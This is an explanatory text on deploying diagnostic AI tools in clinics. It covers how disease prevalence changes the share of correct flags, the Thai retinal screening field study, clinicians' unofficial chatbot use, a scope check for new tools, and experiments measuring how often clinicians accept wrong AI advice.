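Moving a tool to a setting where the disease is rarer makes its flags less likely to be correct. The tool in the earlier example had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of patients had the disease. The table compares that population with a specialist clinic where 20% have it.

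| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic (20%) | General screening (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 10 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 9 |
| False flags | 80 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 8% |
| Unflagged patients who have the disease | 20 of 740 (1 in 37) | 1 of 892 |

There is a shortcut for trying other values. A flag multiplies the odds of disease by

sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

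A flag from a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity multiplies the odds of disease by 9. At a prevalence of 20%, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4, so 69% of flags are right. At 10%, half are right. At 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, and only 8% are right. For 69% of flags to be right at a prevalence of 1% with the same sensitivity, the tool could raise only about 4 false flags per 1,000 patients instead of 99, which would require a specificity of about 99.6%.

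According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026), the first retinal screening tool to win FDA clearance had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity in a trial of 900 primary care patients. At that accuracy, about 70% of positive results would be correct if 20% of the patients screened had the condition, but only about 9% would be correct if 1% had it.

A doctor in the specialist clinic sees about seven in ten flags confirmed and reasonably learns to trust them. If the doctor then moves to a screening program that uses the same software, the display and the published accuracy are the same, but only one flag in twelve is right. The doctor's trust was based on the clinic's confirmation rate, which depended on its patients as well as on the model. The doctor may also have stopped checking flags closely, as people often do with a tool that usually works.

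Moving from screening to a specialist clinic is also risky. A doctor used to screening has almost never seen an unflagged patient turn out to have the disease, but in the specialist clinic one unflagged patient in 37 has it. The doctor may also dismiss flags out of habit, although most flags in the clinic are correct.

The calculation holds sensitivity and specificity constant, which is a simplification. Screening tends to find earlier and milder disease, which is often harder to detect. If sensitivity fell as well, fewer than 8% of the flags would be right.

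### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

A validated tool can also work poorly because of the room, the camera or the internet connection. A well-known example comes from a 2020 field study in which Google researchers watched nurses use a tool to screen people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness.

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to 10 weeks to reply. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), Google's system could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under 10 minutes.

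Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). They found that the model required better images than the clinics could reliably produce. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

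Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean missing work. Nurses lost time retaking photographs and were frustrated at having to refer patients whose images looked healthy to them. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but in the first two hours "we could only screen 10 patients."

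In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the model on 7,651 patients in the Thai screening program and found that it was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Retinal specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Such accuracy figures do not measure how many patients have to return because a photograph was too dark.

Rejecting a poor image is also safer than guessing from it, so lowering the quality threshold could have spared patients wasted journeys but caused some disease to be missed. The researchers instead changed what happened after a rejection. As Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. The tool also had benefits in the clinics. Nurses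 could identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner, and one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

Poor images are also a problem outside Thailand. MDedge, a medical news service, describes a later comparison in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics employed a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care. The clinics may have differed in other ways, but who takes the photographs is an obvious thing to check before moving a tool between the two settings.

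### Clinicians' unofficial use of chatbots

A hospital can look up the intended use of a tool it has bought, but clinicians also use general-purpose chatbots that nobody at the hospital has assessed. Researchers call this practice "shadow AI".

Surveys give only a rough idea of how common unofficial use of AI is in diagnosis. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians. Of those who answered the question about uses, 72% used AI for at least one purpose in their practice, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The 17% includes physicians using tools that hospitals provide, so the share using AI unofficially for diagnosis must be lower.

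*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 UK GPs. A quarter used generative AI in clinical practice, and 27% of those users asked it to suggest possible diagnoses, about 7% of all respondents. Only 3% said their employer had prohibited such tools, but 85% said their employer had not encouraged their use, and 95% had no professional training in using them.

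Clinicians have also adopted chatbots built for medicine. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) describes how 950,000 US clinicians used one, OpenEvidence. Its monthly users grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis accounted for 13.9% of queries. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they most need help but are least able to recognize a wrong answer.

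*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson and Holmén, 2026) analyzed written answers from a survey of 357 physicians in the winter of 2023–24. Some used chatbots like a colleague, for a second opinion or for ideas about a rare case, and said the tools made up for gaps in their hospital's own systems. Chatbots have improved greatly since then, so the temptation to use them this way is probably stronger now.

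Regulation may add to the problem. 商傳媒's *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an investigation based on more than 50 interviews with European hospital staff, academics and patient advocates. Overworked doctors were entering identifiable patient data into ChatGPT and Gemini. Hospital managers found the EU's overlapping rules almost impossible to follow, and the same rules kept European start-ups from supplying hospitals with approved tools. The interviews do not show how common this use of chatbots is.

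Much less is known about the errors that result. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, from the US patient safety organization ECRI, ranks chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. ECRI asked one chatbot whether a return electrode, a pad that carries current away from the body during electrosurgery, could go over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said it could, and following that advice could burn the patient. ECRI's experts also report that chatbots have suggested incorrect diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

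These examples show what can go wrong, but they give no error rate because the total number of questions asked is not reported. ECRI's tests also excluded medical chatbots such as OpenEvidence, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) expanded its reporting network to collect and investigate AI errors and called for more data on them.

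A diagnostic tool's performance depends partly on who uses it, so good test scores aren't enough to show that it suits a particular use. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. When volunteers asked the questions, the results were worse than those from a Google search. A doctor would probably describe a case better than a volunteer, but GPT-4 also lost most of its advantage when the 50 physicians in the earlier trial used it.

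The version of a tool also matters, because a hospital that reads about the newest model's performance cannot assume that its staff are using that model. In *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology* (2026), a survey of 111 respondents, 25% had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and 45% mainly used the free version.

### When off-label use is justified

Off-label use means knowingly using an authorized tool outside its stated purpose. For example, a radiologist might run an adult nodule detector on a teenager's scan, with a recorded reason and extra checks. A doctor who pastes the same patient's history into a personal chatbot account is making unapproved use of a product that has no authorized diagnostic purpose. Whether the law treats a chatbot as a medical device is a separate question. Accidental use, as when a network sends a child's scan to a tool meant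 for adults, is neither off-label nor unapproved use, because nobody has weighed the risk.

The case for off-label use is strongest for children, because the alternative is often no tool. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that only 42 of 952 AI devices (4.4%) carried a label specifically covering patients under 18, and 10 of the 18 clinical areas had no such device. Pediatricians already face this problem with medicines. *Ethical considerations in AI for child health* (2025) explains that off-label prescribing is common in children because fewer medicines are approved for them and the law restricts trials. Off-label prescribing also brings more uncertainty about benefits and a higher risk of side effects.

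Even a weakened tool could help in the right role. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 nodules in children, and an adult tool finds 50. If their misses are independent, the tool will find half of the 20 that the radiologist missed, for a total of 90. But a radiologist who relies on the tool may search less carefully, as the students in the prescribing experiment did. If the radiologist then finds only 60, the tool adds half of the remaining 40, and the total is 80, no better than the radiologist alone. A department that permits such use should therefore have the radiologist finish reading before seeing the tool's marks, and never treat the absence of a mark as reassurance. It must also weigh the false marks, since each could lead to another scan and more radiation for a child.

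The comparison with medicines has limits. A doctor can adjust a drug dose for a child based on the child's weight and how the body handles the drug, but a model's errors in a new group of patients are harder to predict, so testing matters more. *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* (2026) tested whether the signs of celiac disease in tissue are similar enough in adults and children for an adult-trained model to work on both, using children's samples from clinics new to the model. A department could likewise start with a medical reason to expect the tool to work, then test it on local cases before anyone relies on it.

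Unapproved chatbot use does not meet this standard, but a ban may only hide it. Petersson and Holmén argue against relying on a ban alone, because the tools meet real needs. A hospital could ask staff what they use chatbots for, without threat of punishment, and then assess a product for those tasks. That might also ease privacy concerns. In the AMA survey, 71% of physicians were concerned about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided.

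### A scope check

A department could run the following check before it introduces a tool. The check takes a few days of work and requires a clinician who will use the tool and someone who understands the equipment and network.

1. **Compare the uses.** Describe the planned use under the same six headings as the maker's statement: patients, input, task, setting, user and role. Mark every difference and every point the statement leaves open. Each one needs evidence, a restriction or a recorded off-label decision.
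2. **Estimate the flags.** Find out how common the disease is among local patients and calculate how many flags to expect. A clinic that screens 1,000 patients a month with the 90% tool at 1% prevalence must review 108 flags, of which 99 are false. If it has no staff for that, the tool is not ready for use there.
3. **Try the local equipment.** Run the tool on 100 consecutive local recordings without showing clinicians the results, and count the rejections. If it rejects 20, the true rate probably lies between 13% and 29%.
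4. **Test known cases.** At 1% prevalence, those 100 recordings would include about one patient with the disease, so the department must add confirmed cases from its archive. Thirty cases are a bare minimum. Even if the tool finds all 30, it could still be missing nearly 10% of cases.
5. **Follow the patient.** Work out what happens to a patient whose result is positive, negative or missing, and to everyone in the waiting room when the network fails. The Thai clinics needed a better answer for missing results.
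6. **Block foreseeable misuse.** A hospital that treats children can filter scans by date of birth, so that none of theirs reach an adult tool.
7. **Decide who can stop it.** Name someone with the authority to switch the tool off, and agree on how staff will notice that it is failing. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gives buyers similar advice, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The night shift needs to know whom to call.

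After a change, the department can repeat the steps that the change affects. A new camera requires another 100 recordings, and a new group of patients requires a new comparison of uses and a new estimate of flags. Showing the tool's result before the doctor's own reading changes the tool's role, even if the software stays the same. After a software update, the department should rerun the archived cases and compare each result with the old one, because two versions can have the same overall accuracy but miss different patients.

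## Testing how clinicians respond to wrong advice

Restricting a tool to its intended use reduces its errors but does not eliminate them, so a hospital also needs to know how its clinicians respond when the advice is wrong. Ordinary records rarely show this, because tool errors may be infrequent and nobody writes down what the doctor would have decided without the tool. Researchers therefore test clinicians on cases with known answers.

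### The basic test

In the usual design, a clinician reads a case and records an answer without help, then sees the tool's advice and records a final answer. Some of the advice is wrong. Researchers either insert the errors deliberately or keep the mistakes of a real model. Participants may know that the tool is fallible, but they do not know which advice is wrong.

Suppose a dermatologist correctly diagnoses psoriasis, the tool suggests eczema, and she switches to eczema. Without a record of her first answer, nobody could tell whether she made the mistake on her own or because of the tool.

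Researchers may ask clinicians for a second answer, this time with advice, minutes or weeks after the first. A second look minutes later can change a clinician's mind even without advice, and a clinician who rereads the case weeks later may judge it differently for no particular reason. Researchers could measure how many answers would change anyway by having a control group answer twice without advice.

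### Measuring reliance in both directions

The test yields two rates:

RAIR = right advice adopted / cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the tool right

RSR = right answers kept / cases in which the clinician was first right and the tool wrong

Both rates leave out cases where the clinician and the tool were both right or both wrong, because choosing between them could not improve or worsen the result. A clinician who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who ignores all advice has the opposite scores. Only a clinician who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

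Average accuracy combines the two behaviors. In the earlier 1,000-case example, a clinician who always deferred to the tool became more accurate overall despite giving up 80 right answers.

### An LLM that cites its sources

A recent dermatology experiment provides enough detail to separate the errors physicians corrected after seeing AI advice from the new errors they made. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an LLM system that retrieves passages from guidelines and a textbook and cites them to support its answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing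 their own. The wrong answers were CORA's own mistakes, and the study invitation did not mention that CORA would make any.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted right advice in 110 of the 171 cases where it could help them (a RAIR of 64.3%) and kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong (an RSR of 64.6%).

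| First answer and advice | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Physician wrong, CORA wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| Total | 736 | 608 | 128 |

The net gain was 110 − 23 = 87 decisions, or 11.8% of 736, which matches the rise in accuracy. Only 17 of the 23 harmful reversals followed wrong advice. In the other six, the physician and CORA had agreed on the right answer before the physician switched to a wrong one. An unconvincing citation may have made the physician doubt the right answer, or some of these may have been slips. These six are not over-reliance, so counting all 23 reversals as automation bias would overstate it by about a third.

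Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to safety here. If the physicians had switched to CORA's answer whenever it contradicted their own correct one, they would have got another 31 decisions wrong, but their accuracy would still have risen, to 78.4%. If they had accepted all of CORA's answers, they would have scored 87.5%, better than they actually did. A hospital that judged its staff by accuracy alone would therefore rate highest the clinicians who provided no check on the tool.

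In 61 cases, physicians rejected correct advice that would have helped them. They gave in to wrong advice far less often. The GPs in Goddard's prescribing experiment kept their right answers about as often as these physicians did (an estimated RSR of 66%), but accepted useful advice much less often (a RAIR of about 38%).

The experiment had no group that answered twice without CORA, so some of the 110 corrections may have come from simply thinking again. The questions also favored CORA, because Chanda and colleagues drew them from the 45.5% of their question bank for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient. In a clinic, doctors would also ask about matters that the guidelines barely cover.

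### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Citations should help physicians verify an answer, because they can read the cited passage and judge whether it justifies the answer. Chanda and colleagues grouped the disagreements by whether the physician had rated at least one passage as supportive.

| | At least one supportive citation | No supportive citation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
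| Wrong advice resisted (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians kept their own right answer 92% of the time when no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but only 34.8% of the time when a citation did. Of the 17 times that physicians gave in to wrong advice, 15 involved a citation that seemed to support it.

A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. For example, a guideline may correctly state that an antibiotic treats rosacea, but that antibiotic may not be the best choice for a patient whose rosacea consists of flushing and visible blood vessels. A physician who checks only whether the passage is relevant can miss this problem.

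The physicians had good reason to take citations seriously. CORA was right 92.9% of the time on questions where most raters found a supportive passage, compared with 65.8% on the others. In disagreements without a supportive citation, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 cases. Physicians who rejected such advice avoided most of CORA's errors but also turned down 33 right answers.

The difference in resistance is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because it rests on 48 decisions. The 95% intervals for resistance are 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and 79% to 100% without one. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already partly persuaded may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. To settle the question, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs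 right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict the answer, or no passage.

CORA used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The same system scored 93.0% on the larger set of benchmark questions when it used GPT-5. A stronger model would give physicians fewer wrong answers, but nobody has tested whether physicians would catch a larger share of those that remained.

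### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps decide the patient's next steps. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

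| Radiologists | Number | Correct rating after a right suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong AI suggestion.

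Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every image, so the experiment did not measure how well they would have done alone. Without that baseline, nobody can calculate an RSR from these results. The fall from about 80% to 20% probably reflects the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones. Sánchez adds that the tool was simulated, that its 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings.

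A newer experiment did include unaided readings and tested what happens when AI misses a cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes the work of a group led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham, which tracked readers' eyes as they examined mammograms. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they read alone and 39% with the AI. They also looked at these cases less, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

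These readers resemble the students who looked up a dangerous drug less often when the software failed to flag it. The missing mark seems to have made the readers search less as well as suspect less. The sample was small, though, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI was wrong in nearly half of the 60 test cases, with 14 false negatives and 14 false positives.

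Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so clinicians might still be misled if a hospital replaced its AI tool with a colleague's opinion.

### Estimating tumor cells under time pressure

Radiologists and pathologists often work quickly, which leaves them less time to check advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this with 28 pathology experts, most of them pathologists with more than 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images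 had a ten-second countdown.

Because the answers were percentages, an expert could move part of the way toward the AI's estimate. The researchers measured this as

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

Suppose a sample contains 20% tumor cells. A pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. Reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. Even this partial shift crosses the researchers' 25% threshold, the minimum for a certain kind of DNA test. The laboratory might then test a sample with too little tumor and get a false negative.

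The experts' average reliance was 0.51, so they gave the AI about as much weight as their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias only when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert's final estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (about 7%). In another 29, the AI's estimate led an expert to switch from the wrong side to the correct one.

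On this measure, experts who followed the AI across the threshold more often did so for the worse. Yet the AI made their estimates more accurate on average. Without a countdown, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A laboratory that looked only at the mean error would have approved the tool without noticing the 38 samples. The AI may not have caused all 38, however, because an expert's estimate can change enough in two weeks to cross a threshold even without AI.

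Automation bias occurred equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 of 280 estimates each. Reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with the countdown, a small but statistically significant increase. In the cases of automation bias, the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. That may be right, but each average comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

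Relying more on the tool under time pressure may have been sensible. With the countdown, the experts' mean error was 15.3 points without AI and 12.2 with it, so the tool more than made up for the accuracy they lost by hurrying. It is unclear whether this holds on a busy hospital shift. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a laboratory usually comes from a large caseload. A countdown on one image does not reproduce the fatigue of the hundredth case, or the temptation to accept the tool's answer to finish the list. They also review earlier experiments outside medicine, in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance on automation and sometimes reduced it.

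### Physicians who could see the outcomes

The experiments above gave clinicians no feedback, and clinicians might stop following a bad tool once they saw the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two online experiments with physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labeled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

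The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. Physicians nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving an average of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups.

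Because the physicians acted on the labels, their results seemed to confirm them. At those treatment rates, a physician would treat about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others, and would see about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. The gap arises entirely because more patients in the first group received a useful drug. To notice the error, the physician would have to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at the same rate in both groups. A typical physician also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug.

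In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of the patients falsely labeled "highly sensitive" and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that a physician who knows nothing about a disease has good reason to defer to a classification system, and that they did not tell participants whether anyone had validated this one. In practice, doctors would also know the patient's history and have more than two options. The treatment rates are averages over all 60 patients, so they do not show whether physicians followed the labels less toward the end. The final ratings show that, after seeing every outcome, physicians still believed in a difference that did not exist.

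Clinicians may keep accepting wrong advice even when they are told after each case whether it was correct. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases each, 11 of which came with a wrong recommendation. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost points. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%).

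Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway. This is a reason for hospitals not to rely on a trust survey in place of a test of behavior. The 50% includes cases in which participants did not know the diagnosis, since they gave no answer of their own before seeing the advice. Most participants were nurses judging diagnoses that a doctor would normally make.

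### A trial with very little harmful adoption

In a large lung pathology trial, by contrast, all eight pathologists were more accurate with an AI model than without it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had each pathologist diagnose 658 cases with and without the model, four weeks apart, which produced 5,264 pairs of diagnoses. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it.

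In 477 pairs, pathologists were wrong without the model and right with it. The reverse happened in 32 pairs, and in 12 of those (0.2% of all pairs), the pathologist adopted a wrong prediction. Improvements outnumbered harmful adoptions by about 40 to 1. The trial used real slides and a real model with its own errors, so its result deserves more weight than one from a simulated tool that is wrong a third of the time.

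However, the model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 cases, so pathologists had few chances to adopt wrong advice. In those cases, the pathologist's assisted diagnosis matched the model's error 93 times (77.5%) and was right 26 times. In 81 of the 93 matches, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so Guo and colleagues did not count those 81 as harm. Agreement with the model could still make a mistaken pathologist less likely to ask for a second opinion.

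A fair comparison with CORA requires dividing the 12 harmful adoptions by the number of cases in which the pathologist's unaided diagnosis was right and the model was wrong. The published counts allow at most 39 such cases, so pathologists gave up a right diagnosis in at least 31% of them, close to the 35% (17 of 48) among physicians who used CORA. On this evidence, the lung pathologists received much less wrong advice but were not clearly better at resisting it.

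### Why the figures differ so much

The share of all decisions in which wrong advice replaces a right answer depends on three quantities:

harmful share = *e* × *c* × (1 − RSR)

Here *e* is the share of cases in which the tool is wrong, and *c* is the share of those cases that the clinician would have got right alone. For CORA, 12.5% × 52% × 35% = 2.3%, or 17 of 736 decisions.

The harmful share can differ greatly even when clinicians are equally susceptible to wrong advice. Suppose the RSR is 65%. If the tool is wrong in 2% of cases and the clinician would have been right in a third of those, the harmful share is about 0.2%. If the tool is wrong in half of all cases and the clinician would have been right in half of those, the share is nearly 9%.

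| Experiment | Reported rate | What the rate is a share of | How often the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 0.2% | All assisted diagnoses | 2.3% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% | All assisted estimates | Large errors on about half of the images |
| Chanda and colleagues | 35% | Cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 12.5% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 50% | All wrong advice | 52% |
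| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | 80% | All wrong advice (wrong ratings) | 30% |

Estimating how many patients a tool will harm requires a figure expressed as a share of all decisions, measured at the error rate the tool will have in that hospital. The RSR measures whether clinicians act as a safeguard. The 0.2% is therefore not evidence that pathologists resist bad advice, and the 80% is not a forecast of errors in breast screening.

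Seeding also affects which cases contain the errors. A real model tends to fail on cases that clinicians also find hard. Without help, the physicians in the dermatology experiment were right in 73% of the cases that CORA got right and 52% of those it got wrong. Researchers who seed errors can put them in easy cases, where more clinicians start with the right answer and could be misled, but where they also have better reasons to reject wrong advice. Seeded errors can also be more or less plausible than a real model's, which could raise or lower the measured effect of the advice.

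The task also affects how easily wrong advice sways a clinician. A radiologist choosing between neighboring categories on a scale has little firm evidence against a suggestion, and a pathologist estimating a percentage can move toward the tool's estimate without deciding to follow it. A physician answering a multiple-choice question, by contrast, has to abandon one answer for another.

### What experience changes

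In most of these experiments, experienced clinicians followed wrong advice less often than less experienced ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported a false finding, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

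Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, found an even sharper contrast. When their tool suggested the wrong diagnosis, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. But this is very weak evidence, because the published percentages imply only ten such decisions, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians.

These results may partly reflect knowledge, since experienced clinicians are more likely to know the right answer before they see the advice, which makes a wrong suggestion easier to reject. Researchers would have to compare RSR between junior and senior staff to separate knowledge from resistance to wrong advice, but the groups have been too small.

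Relying less on advice also does not necessarily mean judging better. In the tumor cell experiment, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, or about 0.18 from the least to the most experienced. That figure covers both good and bad estimates, so it does not establish that senior experts could tell them apart. In Goddard's study, more experienced GPs likewise changed fewer answers without becoming more accurate.

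Senior clinicians may also gain less from a good tool. In the lung pathology trial, the model raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 percentage points and senior pathologists' by 4.4. A hospital that limited the tool to senior staff would lose most of that benefit. It would also still need other checks, because seniority gives only some protection against the tool's errors. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion.

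Medical expertise may matter more when the advice comes with a persuasive explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. LLM explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians did not show this pattern. Knowledge of AI is a different kind of expertise. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong LLM advice still misled physicians who had completed a course in AI.

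### Planning a local test

A department can run the basic test on archived cases, with no risk to patients. The number of cases matters most. To estimate an RSR of about 65% to within ten percentage points, the department needs roughly 87 decisions in which the clinician's initial answer is right and the tool's advice is wrong. In the lung pathology trial, at most 39 of 5,264 decisions were of this kind, so a department that waited for a similarly accurate model to make such errors would need nearly 12,000 decisions to collect 87.

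Seeding wrong advice makes the test feasible. If 30% of the advice is wrong and clinicians would be right alone in 70% of cases, about 21% of decisions count toward the RSR, and 415 decisions are enough. Twenty-one clinicians answering 20 cases each could provide them. With the same settings, another 21% of decisions count toward the RAIR, so one test measures both. In practice, the test needs somewhat more decisions, because answers from the same clinician tend to be similar.

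The seeded errors should look like mistakes the tool makes, so the department should start with the tool's known failures. A few clinicians should answer twice without advice, to show how many answers change anyway. Some sessions should take place during normal working hours with a normal caseload, since nobody yet knows how well a countdown imitates those conditions. A 30% error rate may also put clinicians on their guard. The department can estimate harm in practice by using the measured RSR and the tool's real error rate in the formula above, but the estimate will be too low if staff are less watchful when errors are rare.

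## Training users and maintaining their unaided skill

A hospital that tests its clinicians in this way will probably find that they accept some wrong advice, and training is an obvious response. That training can be a half-hour demonstration of the software, a lecture on its weaknesses, or practice in catching its mistakes. These are likely to prevent different errors, so the hospital should first decide which errors it most wants to avoid.

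### What different kinds of training can prevent

Training in how to operate a tool covers, for example, how to take a usable recording, where to find the linked drug reference, and what the screen looks like when the tool has produced no result. It would help a nurse whose retinal photographs the software keeps rejecting, but not a doctor who operates the software correctly and believes a false label.

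Training on a tool's limits covers its intended use, its known weaknesses and the share of its flags that are correct among local patients. A doctor who knows that only one flag in twelve is correct in a screening program has a reason to check each one. But the doctor has to remember this while using the tool, and training cannot cover failures that nobody has discovered yet.

Clinicians practise detecting errors by working through cases in which some of the tool's advice is incorrect, then learning which advice was wrong. This prepares them for the tool's errors in ordinary cases within its intended use.

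| Use error | Training most likely to prevent it |
|---|---|
| Reading a missing result as a negative one | Operating the tool |
| Acting on a result from a blurred recording | Operating the tool |
| Running an adult tool on a child's scan | Knowing where it fails |
| Sending a patient home because a triage tool raised no flag | Knowing where it fails |
| Prescribing a dangerous drug because no alert appeared | Practising error detection |
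| Changing a right diagnosis to match wrong advice | Practising error detection |
| Rejecting right advice | Practising on a mix of right and wrong advice |

These pairings follow from the content of the training, not from experiments that compared the three kinds.

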